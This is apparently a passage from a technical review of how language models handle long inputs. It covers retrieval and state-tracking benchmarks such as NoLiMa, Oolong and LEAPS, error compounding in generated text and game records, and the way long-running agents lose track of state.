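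Current models score near the maximum on tests of finding a fact in a long document. *LEAPS* averages four such tests, including a key lookup from *HELMET* (2024) and needle-in-a-haystack tests with several needles. The five proprietary models in the study had average scores near the maximum at 512,000 tokens, and the strongest open models scored above 90% at 128,000.

Two slightly harder tests show how much performance depends on the task. In MRCR, a long conversation contains several similar requests, and the model must return the response to a particular one, such as the second poem about a topic. In GraphWalks, the model is given a list of the connections in a network and must find which points can be reached from a given start, here in at most five steps. The table shows scores for two sizes of Google's open Gemma 4 model.

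| Test | Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding stated facts | 31 billion parameters | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Finding stated facts | 12 billion parameters | 99.7% | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| MRCR | 31 billion parameters | 91.1% | 71.7% | 62.8% |
| MRCR | 12 billion parameters | 73.3% | 48.6% | 29.9% |
| GraphWalks | 31 billion parameters | 75.1% | 76.7% | 42.7% |
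| GraphWalks | 12 billion parameters | 42.9% | 53.8% | 33.2% |

In RULER, a model's effective context length is the longest input at which its accuracy stays above a fixed threshold (*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, 2026). With a threshold of 65%, the larger Gemma model has an effective length of at least 128,000 tokens for stated facts, 64,000 for GraphWalks and 32,000 for MRCR. A figure for how much text a model can handle therefore means little unless the task is specified.

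### When the question and the answer share no words

In most needle tests, the question repeats words from the needle, so a model can find the answer by matching them. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes these matches. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that this museum is in Helsinki. Hong and colleagues count 72.4% of the question pairs as requiring such outside knowledge, so a wrong answer can result from missing knowledge as well as from failing to find the needle.

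Two small open models show how much difference this makes. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives their accuracy on NoLiMa and on a more ordinary question-answering test:

| Model | Test | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary questions | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
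| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary questions | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |

The models are almost equal on ordinary questions, but at 32,000 tokens the larger one answers four times as many NoLiMa questions correctly. Adjusting the position encoding to suit each question raised the larger model's score at that length from 17.2% to 29.1%, so the unmodified model must have had the knowledge to answer some of the questions it missed.

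*Context Rot* tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by adding irrelevant text while keeping the question and needle fixed. In short texts, the better models found even needles that only loosely resembled the question. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster for these needles than for close matches. The difficulty of the question cannot explain the decline, since only the amount of irrelevant text changed.

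Text that resembles the answer lowers accuracy more than unrelated text does. In one experiment, models had to find the best writing advice from a college classmate in a text that also contained similar sentences, such as one about advice from a professor. One such sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer texts. GPT models tended to give a confident wrong answer, while Claude models more often said that they could not find the answer. *UNREAL* (2026) found the same pattern on NoLiMa. Passages that a search had picked out as relevant lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones, and the gap grew with the amount of text. This fits the earlier analysis of attention, in which entries with scores close to the highest one take weight from the right token.

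Hong and colleagues also shuffled the sentences of the haystack, and all 18 models did better than with the sentences in their original order. They could not explain this. In another test, they asked 306 questions about chat histories of about 113,000 tokens, then repeated the questions with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Reasoning raised scores on both versions, but scores on the short version were still higher.

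### Combining scattered facts

When an answer depends on many parts of a text, a model cannot succeed by finding one passage. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) includes a test built from short items such as news headlines, text messages and app reviews, each with a date and a user number. A model might have to identify the most common category, count the items a group of users wrote in one category, or determine whether a category became more frequent after a certain date. Classifying one item is easy, and the test excludes items that two weaker models both got wrong. A numerical answer that is off by one scores 75%, and each further unit of error multiplies the score by 0.75.

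A second test uses transcripts of a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons. Fans have counted every dice roll and spell by hand, and their counts serve as the correct answers. Episodes average 55,000 tokens.

| Model | Short items: 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | Transcripts: 55,000 tokens | 175,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9% | 81.9% | 62.4% | 64.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 76.1% | 46.4% | 58.7% | 36.5% |
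| GPT-5 mini | 85.1% | 64.6% | 40.9% | 49.9% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 71.0% | 47.8% | 39.3% | 43.1% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4% | 55.7% | 48.0% | 50.6% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8% | 47.3% | 23.1% | 45.7% | 25.4% |

The full-size GPT-5 outscored its smaller versions at every length, but its score did not always fall by a smaller proportion. On the short items, GPT-5 kept 54% of its 8,000-token score at 128,000 tokens, while GPT-5 mini kept 48% and GPT-5 nano 55%. On the transcripts, GPT-5 kept 62% of its score from one episode to three, compared with 48% and 54% for the smaller two. Partial credit and lucky guesses keep even poor scores above zero, which probably makes the weakest model's decline look smaller than it is.

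When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct category next to every item, scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points across four models, and the gain was not consistently larger for long inputs. Classifying the items was therefore not the main difficulty. The models still had to pick out the relevant items and count them.

Some of the decline comes from models that gave no answer. With 256,000 tokens of short items, Gemini 3 Pro used up its output limit while reasoning in 45% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 64%. At that length, GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5 because it usually declined to answer. It attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, or about 17% overall. GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right, or about 37% overall. A model that refuses a task it would probably fail may be more useful than one that guesses, but this scoring gives no credit for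 refusing.

More reasoning effort helped GPT-5 nano on shorter inputs but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. A GPT-5 agent with a search tool and code execution scored 16 to 18 points lower on the transcripts than GPT-5 did when it read them in full.

### Twelve tasks from LEAPS

*LEAPS* was designed to separate recall from two other abilities, state tracking and pattern learning. Its state-tracking tasks need only a small, bounded amount of memory, however long the input is. In its pattern-learning tasks, the model sees many examples of some behaviour and has to predict the next case, which should get easier with more examples.

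The researchers tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 tokens or more, up to 512,000 for the proprietary models. Every task except the machine-learning project has a simple baseline, a guess that makes almost no use of the long input. The last column shows the average score of all models on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

| Task | What the model has to give | Baseline | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
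| Cups | Positions of three balls after many cup swaps | Random positions | 26% |
| Coins | Number of coins in three piles after additions, removals and swaps | The starting numbers | 62% |
| Order book | How much of a new market order would trade, and at what price | The new order's own size and price | 43% |
| Machine-learning project | The next valid command towards one of several goals | None | 36% |
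| Code tracking | Three to five lines of a file after a series of commits | The original lines, which are always wrong | 30% |
| Commit order | Which two neighbouring commits are out of order | A random pair | 29% |
| Rock-paper-scissors | The odds of each player's next move | One third each | 48% |
| Paper ranking | The order in which a reviewer with hidden preferences would rank papers | The order given | 37% |
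| Market data | Which of five ranges a price movement falls in | No movement | 23% |
| Social media | The same, from posts about an asset | No movement | 23% |
| Chess | The next move of a particular strong player | A random legal move | 12% |
| Forecasting | The probability of a real event | The market's estimate, or 50% | 71% |

These percentages are not comparable between tasks, because some tasks give partial credit. In the coins task, for example, piles hold up to 100 coins and the score is 100% minus the average error in coins.

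The code tasks use real changes from public software projects in 2026, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. In code tracking, the first fifth of the input shows the files at the start of a month, and the rest lists the commits (sets of saved edits) that followed, with their messages. The question always concerns lines that have changed, so copying the original file earns no credit. For commit order, the researchers swap two consecutive commits where the second edits a line that the first added. To find the swapped pair, a model has to detect a commit that changes a line that does not exist yet.

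The cups task has 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and the question is about one table, so only about one swap in a hundred matters to the answer. If each swap takes about 15 tokens, an input of 128,000 tokens has around 8,500 swaps, about 85 of them at the right table. A model that picked out those 85 and had an independent 1% chance of error on each would follow all of them correctly 43% of the time. At 512,000 tokens there would be about 340 relevant swaps, and the chance would fall to 3%.

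### How scores change with length

Across the models, recall stayed fairly steady between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, while state tracking declined smoothly. The largest drops on the new tasks were 80% of the model's score at 8,000 tokens. Pattern learning sometimes improved at moderate lengths before declining. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, did better at 32,000 tokens than at 8,000 and then levelled off, while the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol declined.

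*LEAPS* gives its averages in standard deviations. The table below converts them to a scale from 0 (no credit on any of the six state-tracking tasks) to 100 (full marks on all six). For the open models, the table shows base versions, which have not been further trained to follow instructions or reason.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98 | 80 | 75 |
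| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95 | 76 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97 | 87 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 84 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97 | 72 | 53 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 56 | 43 | 32 |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | 46 | 35 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 51 | 40 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 55 | 38 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 51 | 35 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 40 | 27 | 24 |
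| Simple baselines | 33 | 28 | 26 |

The proprietary models solved nearly all the tasks at 8,000 tokens, so they could follow the tasks and do the individual steps. At 128,000 tokens they still scored well above the baselines. At 512,000 they often scored close to the baselines on the cups, coins and order book tasks, and sometimes below them. Open models with up to 70 billion parameters were already near the baselines at 128,000.

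The 80% figure may overstate the effect of length on state tracking for some models. Reasoning models received 16,000 extra tokens for their reasoning, which together with a 128,000-token input can exceed a model's context limit. Their scores then fall to almost zero, mostly because of the limit rather than a failure to track changes.

### Larger models within a family

Larger models usually scored higher, but their scores did not consistently fall less as documents got longer. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 23 points and the smaller Terra lost 26, a difference too small to mean much with 50 samples per task. The larger Qwen3.5 lost 19 points and the smaller one lost 29. In the other three pairs, the larger model lost more: 36 points against 27 for Claude, 25 against 20 for Gemma, and 27 against 16 for Llama. The small Llama and Gemma models started closer to the baselines,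 which left them less room to fall, and they ended just below them. At 128,000 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Llama no longer scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter one.

### What the models do with the changes

Changing the mix of operations in the coins task gives some indication of how models compute these states. In the standard task, 10% of the changes are swaps between piles, and the rest add or remove a coin. Raising the share of swaps to 90% cut scores on short inputs by as much as half. This fits the theory covered earlier, which puts swaps at the hardest level of state tracking. At 128,000 tokens, models scored about 60% on both versions, which is worse than they would have scored by repeating the starting numbers.

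The researchers also listed the market orders from newest to oldest. A model that updated an internal order book line by line should find this much harder, since it would read each order before the ones that determine its effect. The difference was under 3 points for most models, including Kimi Linear, which has recurrent components. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that models gather the relevant facts at the end instead of updating a state as they read. The evidence is weaker at long lengths, where models already near the baseline can't score much lower.

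Wrong answers can also come from outdated lines. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* cites earlier work in which accuracy fell towards zero as interfering text accumulated, and most errors were values that a later update had replaced. In the hotel log, the same error would be naming a previous guest of room 12.

The six state-tracking tasks do not seem to measure a single skill, however. Models that did well on one task usually did well on the others, but cups scores had little relation to scores on any other task. Scores on code tracking and the machine-learning project correlated positively with several of the pattern-learning scores.

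### Reasoning and its budget

Reasoning helped at short lengths and often hurt at longer ones. At 8,000 tokens, the reasoning version of the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 66 on the scale above, and its base version scored 51. At 16,000 tokens the reasoning version scored 31 and the base version 46, and at 128,000 tokens they scored 10 and 32. The base versions of Nemotron 3, an open Nvidia model, also did better than the reasoning version. The versions of Gemma 4 and Kimi Linear in these tests, whose further training was not mainly for long reasoning, came closer to their base versions at 128,000 tokens.

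The researchers varied the reasoning budget between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, on inputs of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Scores sometimes rose as the budget increased to 16,000 and then levelled off. One trace shows a possible reason. A Qwen3.5 model went through the cup swaps one by one and ran out of tokens at number 817, less than a tenth of the way through by the estimate above. Copying out every swap in a 128,000-token input would take about as many tokens as the input, so doubling the budget to 32,000 would still not be enough. Writing out only the swaps for the table in question would take a few thousand tokens. The plateau may reflect a poor choice of method more than a limit on what written reasoning can do.

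GPT-OSS-120B failed differently on the market data. In two examples, the answer matched the last number in the list, and the model treated this as the rule without using the rest of the input.

### Limits of the test

*LEAPS* did not let models run code and instructed them not to rely on it for state tracking, so its scores are weak evidence of how agents with an interpreter would perform. It ran the proprietary models at medium reasoning effort, and a higher setting might have improved their scores. It also tested these models on only 50 samples per task. If a model's true accuracy on a task with right-or-wrong answers is 50%, its measured score has a standard error of about 7 points.

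Companies have also released stronger models since, but frontier models struggled with long sequences of the harder kinds of state tracking in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. Those tests also use artificial sequences, whereas *AgentLongBench* (2026) generates long records of agents working in a simulated environment. Accuracy dropped sharply as the episodes grew longer, but length was not the only cause. At the same total length, models did worse when the answer lay in dense tool output, where they had to extract and match the right fields.

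## Errors and lost state in sequences that models generate

When a model writes a story, a game record or a log of its own work, it reads its own output, so any mistake becomes part of the input for everything that follows. In training with teacher forcing, the model reads existing text instead of its own output. Researchers have studied the consequences by measuring the statistics of generated text, replaying generated games and checking long calculations step by step.

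### How dependence falls in generated text

Shen (2019), in *Mutual Information Scaling and Expressive Power of Sequence Models*, tested whether networks generate text with the same long-range dependence as the text they learned from. In the first test, networks were trained on 10,000 artificial sequences of 512 zeros and ones, in which the mutual information between two symbols fell as the distance between them to the power −0.4. Each network then generated 2,000 new sequences. In the output of simple recurrent networks, mutual information fell exponentially. Widening these networks slowed the decay only up to a point, beyond which mutual information still fell by a factor of about 2.7 over every 100 symbols or so. LSTMs came closer to the original curve, and a transformer with a single small layer reproduced the power law well.

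Shen then trained networks on the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-2 and generated two megabytes of text from each. In the training articles, mutual information between characters fell exponentially with distance over the first 10 characters, then as distance to the power −0.3 between about 50 and 1,000 characters. Character-level LSTMs with at least 32 units reproduced the short-range dependence. At longer distances, the dependence in every LSTM's text fell exponentially instead of following a power law. Text from the two widest LSTMs, with 1,024 and 2,048 units, had too much short-range dependence. Shen links short-range dependence to correct spelling, the middle range to runs of two or three coherent sentences, and the long range to paragraphs that stay on one topic.

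Two features of the experiment made the power-law tail hard to learn. Shen trained the character-level networks on errors traced back over only 100 characters, and kept the version of each network that did best on validation text, which lacked the tail. The accompanying proof covers only recurrent networks without a squashing function. The result is therefore good evidence about these LSTMs but weaker evidence about recurrent networks in general.

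Models did better when they read words instead of characters. The widest word-level LSTM produced a tail out to about 150 characters, though at roughly twice the correct strength, and word-level transformers with three and five layers produced one out to about 500 characters. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on far more text, kept the power-law tail at both sizes tested, 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

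The amount of evidence about long-range relations in the training text may matter as much as the network's design. In *Better Long-Range Dependency By Bootstrapping A Mutual Information Regularizer*, Cao and Xu (2020) point out that text contains many examples of common phrases but few of any particular relation between distant passages. They first trained a network to tell the true next sentence from a random one, then rewarded it for sentences that were informative about each other. The network predicted held-out text better, and its samples were more varied and more strongly connected.

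### Repetition and incoherence

The sampling method also affects the result. Most programs divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. Raising the temperature spreads the choice more evenly across tokens, so the most likely token is chosen less often. In the first section's example, the probability of "all" falls from 59% at temperature 0.5 to 44% at 1 and 35% at 2.

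In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024), Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima generated text with Pythia models at many temperatures. They labelled each word with its part of speech and measured how the correlation between proper nouns changed with the distance between them. At temperature 1, the correlation fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.2. At 0.4, it levelled off above zero because the text kept repeating the same phrase. At 1.6, it fell faster than at temperature 1, and the text was incomprehensible. Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

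Correlations can follow a power law without a critical point, a boundary between order and disorder like the one at which a magnet loses its magnetism. Some researchers have concluded that natural language lies at such a point. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* replaces the trained network with an artificial grammar whose next-token probabilities are known exactly. In sequences of 1,024 tokens, changing the temperature altered the strength and exponent of the correlations, but they followed a power law at every temperature tested. The loops and gibberish of trained models must then come from something the grammar lacks, such as imperfect learning.

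In longer samples, the power-law decay does not hold at long distances, even at moderate temperatures. Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them*, had two small models continue the opening of *Moby-Dick* to a length of 10,000. Between temperatures 0.7 and 1, the similarity between words fell as a power law of the distance between them, up to about 2,000 words. Over distances up to 6,000 words, the text of the model examined, Qwen2.5-1.5B, showed no clear power law at any temperature. The individual curves were noisy, with only ten texts per temperature.

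A generated sequence can match these statistics even if the model has lost track of state. For example, a chess record could have exactly the right correlations between moves but include a move by a piece that was captured long before.

### Generated game records

In *The Chess Transformer* (2020), Noever, Ciolino and Kalin fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on records of real chess games and had it write complete new games. Each run produced about 1,000 games, of which 2% to 8% were unusable. They also report a 10% rate of illegal moves, and their program for playing against the model had to filter out about that share. If one move in ten were illegal, a game of 67 moves, the average length, would almost never be legal throughout, so the 2% to 8% probably counts only games that the replay software could not handle.

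In one of their printed examples of such a record, the first eight moves by each side are legal and follow a well-known opening, the Najdorf variation of the Sicilian Defence. White's ninth move is a rook capture on e6, but neither of White's rooks, on a1 and f1, can reach that square. On move 13, Black's king captures on f8, where Black's own bishop has stood since the start. On move 14, a white rook captures on g1, where White's king has stood since castling on move 8. The record also marks checkmate at move 28 and again at move 29. The model lost track of the position at about the point where memorised openings end, but every entry is still a well-formed chess move and the two sides alternate correctly.

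*The Go Transformer* (Ciolino, Kalin and Noever, 2020) describes training GPT-2 on 56,638 championship games of Go, in which players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid. The model seemed to play well early in the game and worse later. Most of the coherent opening play lasted 30 to 50 moves. GPT-2 could write only 1,024 tokens at a time, or about 170 moves, while a full game can run past 300, and the records often lacked proper start and end marks. The paper gives no error rate, and the file format has no strict error checking, so a viewer can display a faulty game without a warning. *Word Play for Playing Othello (Reverses)* (2022) describes a game of Othello that ended at step 26 of 30, when GPT-3 made an illegal move.

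Later models trained only on chess, such as Karvonen's, made far fewer errors. The early GPT-2 results therefore reflect too little training more than a fixed limit, but they show what a generated game record looks like after the model loses track of the board.

### The argument that errors must compound

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, repeated his claim that autoregressive models are "doomed" for long outputs at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. His argument applies the first section's chain calculation to single tokens, so the chance of a fully correct text shrinks exponentially with its length.

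Models routinely write coherent answers of thousands of tokens, so either their error rates are tiny or the formula does not describe them. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from an error.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the first assumption. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text, which they call key tokens, depend noticeably on distant context. The rest follow from grammar and nearby words, and their error rate should approach zero as context accumulates. The chance that a text is correct then depends mainly on the number of key tokens, k. The table shows this chance if each key token has a 1% chance of being wrong and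 all other tokens are always right.

| How the number of key tokens grows | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 9% of the text | 40% | 0.01% | practically zero |
| Square root of the length | 73% | 37% | 4% |
| Natural logarithm of the length | 93% | 91% | 89% |
| Stops at 50 | 61% | 61% | 61% |

Whether the decay is exponential therefore depends on how k grows with length. If k is a constant 9% of the length, the decay is still exponential, but about eleven times slower. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that k grows more slowly than the text, because even a book contains a limited number of decisive choices, but they have not measured this. The idea is plausible for an essay on one theme. It fails for a sequence of swaps, where nearly every entry affects the final state, so k grows in proportion to the length and the decay is exponential.

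Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, draws a similar distinction based on how output tokens depend on one another. The accumulated error has an upper limit if each token depends only on its neighbours, but a lower limit if tokens depend on others throughout the output. A perfect checker that corrects the text at intervals can keep the error down. Majumdar classes code as short-range, which fits its syntax better than its variables, since a program can use a value set hundreds of lines earlier.

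### Recovery and contagion

The formula changes more drastically if errors are not permanent. Miranda suggested treating a model as either on track or off track. At each step, a model that is on track goes off track with probability e, and one that is off track returns with probability r. The chance of being on track settles at r ÷ (r + e). With e = 1% and r = 10%, this is 91%, whether at 100 steps or at 100,000. Miranda proposed fitting this curve to systems that work with an automatic checker, but reported no results.

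Models do recover in some respects. Mikhaylovskiy saw long generated texts drift into gibberish, return to readable prose and drift away again. Written reasoning also often revises an earlier step. But a model that returns to readable text has not necessarily recovered the correct state. After White's impossible ninth move in the GPT-2 game, the model could have kept writing sensible-looking moves, but the game would still have been illegal because the impossible move stays in the record.

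Errors that stay in the input may also cause further errors. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) expresses this with a simple approximation, in which the error rate at step t is

q_t ≈ q̄ (1 + c)^(t−1)

q̄ is the error rate after a clean prefix, and c is the extra risk that earlier errors add. With q̄ = 0.1% and c = 0.01, the error rate reaches 0.27% at step 100 and 14% at step 500. The formula holds only while the rates are well below one. The paper did not fit c to any data, so these numbers only illustrate how fast contagion could raise the error rate.

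The third remedy is redundancy. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a method that samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer, which raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. Voting works when the chains fail at different places, because the wrong answers then differ while the right ones agree. It does not help when the model lacks a fact and every chain makes the same mistake. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), which builds on the key-token model, cites a count in which two error types made up 86% of failures across 14 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A checker can pinpoint the first type, a reference to an undefined name, but the second, a failed test, shows only that the answer was wrong.

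### Whether the error rate rises within a long task

Research on agents has a similar dispute over compounding. The evaluation organisation METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes in half of its attempts. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that each agent fails at a constant rate per minute of human work. An agent's 80% horizon should then be about a third of its 50% horizon, but in METR's figures in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) it is a sixth to a quarter. Later fits to such data suggested that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

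*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curve of average success against task length cannot show whether the failure rate falls within each task. Suppose that each task has its own constant failure rate, high for some and low for others. The hard tasks nearly all fail even when they are short, so most of the successes come from easy tasks, whose success rate drops little as they get longer. The average curve therefore flattens as if the failure rate fell within each task, even though it is constant in every task.

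If the failure rate stayed constant during each task, even if it differed between tasks, the horizon for succeeding in four out of four attempts at the same task would be a quarter of the horizon for succeeding in one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found it to be shorter by a factor of only about 2.4. Under Zhao's model, this implies that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's later conclusion. Another explanation fits equally well: the early steps of a long task are harder than the same steps would be in a short task. Records of final success are not enough to tell the two apart, so Zhao built an experiment that checks every step.

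Each problem gave a starting value x₀ and two lists of numbers, a and b, and asked for every value of xₖ = aₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ. All values were single digits. The short version had 24 steps, and the long version added 24 more to the same problem. Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, attempted each of 100 problems eight times at each length and could write out its reasoning.

In the first run, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version and 573 of 800 at the long version, so the same steps were harder inside a longer task. The error rate also rose within the long version. With a steady rate, the share of attempts with all 48 steps right would have equalled the chance that two attempts at the same problem both got the first 24 right, but it was 49.5 percentage points lower. Zhao also compared 48 steps with 96 using gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter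 model, and accuracy on the shared steps was 31.5 points lower in the longer version.

Zhao then looked for the cause, using a new set of problems on which Qwen3-8B lost 9.5 points of accuracy. When the model was asked for only 24 values, lengthening the lists from 24 numbers to 48 lowered accuracy by 11.5 points. Asking for all 48 values lowered it by another 1.3. These drops add up to more than 9.5 points because adding a sentence that told the model to stop after 24 values had raised accuracy by 3.3. Most of the loss therefore came from the 24 unneeded numbers in each list, about 144 extra tokens, and little came from writing a longer answer. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists explained about half of the loss.

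The errors also clustered. In an earlier set of runs, Qwen3-8B made its first mistake in steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of attempts when the task ended at step 24, and in 13.4% when it continued to step 48. This may be because the last entries of a list are easy to locate, since the list stops there. The experiment used small models on artificial sums. Other models and tasks can depart from the independent-error formula in the other direction, as when GPT-5.6 Sol did better on Grid-Bench than the formula predicts.

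### Keeping the state in writing

A model that writes down the state after every step does not have to work it out again from the whole record, as the chess section explained. In the first section's chess example, the move that put Black's pawn on h6 was 160 tokens back. If the model writes all 64 squares after every half-move, with one token per square and two for the move, the pawn appears in the most recent board, and each square's previous entry is always 66 tokens before its new one. Attention can easily learn this fixed distance.

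Writing the board after every half-move requires a lot of copying. For the 86 half-moves of that game, the record takes 172 tokens alone and about 5,700 with the boards. The model has to write 5,504 squares correctly, so it needs an accuracy of about 99.987% per square for an even chance of a perfect game, if errors are independent. Writing a board every ten half-moves cuts the copying to a tenth, but the model then has to combine ten moves at once without writing the boards in between. A mistaken board is also more dangerous than a forgotten move, because every later step starts from it. The full record of moves remains available for checking, but it helps only if the model goes back to it.

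Written steps also remove the conjectured limit on tracking swaps, which applies to a transformer that answers in one pass through its layers. Each token the model writes returns as input and passes through all the layers again, so a model with 32 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out up to 32,000 rounds in sequence. To follow swaps among five objects, the model can write the current order after each swap. There are 120 possible orders and 10 possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 entries covers every step. The same network works for sequences of any length as long as it can find the next swap.

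In the trials described in earlier sections, written running totals helped Ebrahimi and colleagues' small transformer learn parity, but Rahmani's model still lost its place among nearly identical lines. Numbering the steps would give the model a distinct marker to search for. The written work must also fit within the reasoning budget. One model in LEAPS used up its budget by copying out every cup swap.

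### Long-running agents

An agent's history is a serialised record that the agent helps to write. It contains instructions, commands, their output and earlier decisions, and the agent has to work out from it what it has done and what remains. METR's researchers read 31 failed runs of an agent built on a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 failed runs of a newer agent. The newer agent adapted to mistakes much better than the older one, which tended to repeat failed actions. It still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback and when it had to look for relevant information without being told to.

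Both observations fit the idea that recovery depends on information from outside the model. A failed test or an error message contradicts the mistaken record, which makes the agent more likely to recover. Without such input, the agent has only its own record to rely on. Most failures in METR's data also do not appear to be chance slips. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in these data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. An agent that fails a task once will therefore often fail it again, and starting over helps less than the simple formula implies.

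Agents that work for hours also have to shorten their history, since it eventually exceeds the model's input limit. Zhao's experiment suggests that removing unneeded text can improve accuracy well before the history reaches that limit. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a method that compresses text into a single anchor token, reducing the context by 99% with a loss of less than 1.5% in accuracy. This is possible only if the questions depend on a few facts that the compression keeps.

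It is hard to know in advance which facts those are. In the hotel log from the previous section, a note of who is now in each room would replace thousands of lines and make the question about room 12 trivial, but it would omit what a guest paid on 3 May. A recurrent network with a fixed-size state has the same limit, though an agent can also keep the original log in a file and search it when the summary lacks a fact the agent needs.

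Rereading works best for facts that the environment stores exactly, such as the current text of a program. The environment does not store the reasons for a decision, an approach that the agent tried and abandoned, or a condition that the user set at the start. If a summary drops one of these, the files will not reveal the omission, and the agent may repeat the abandoned approach or break the condition while every test still passes. Copying the original instructions word for word into each new summary preserves them and adds a few hundred tokens.
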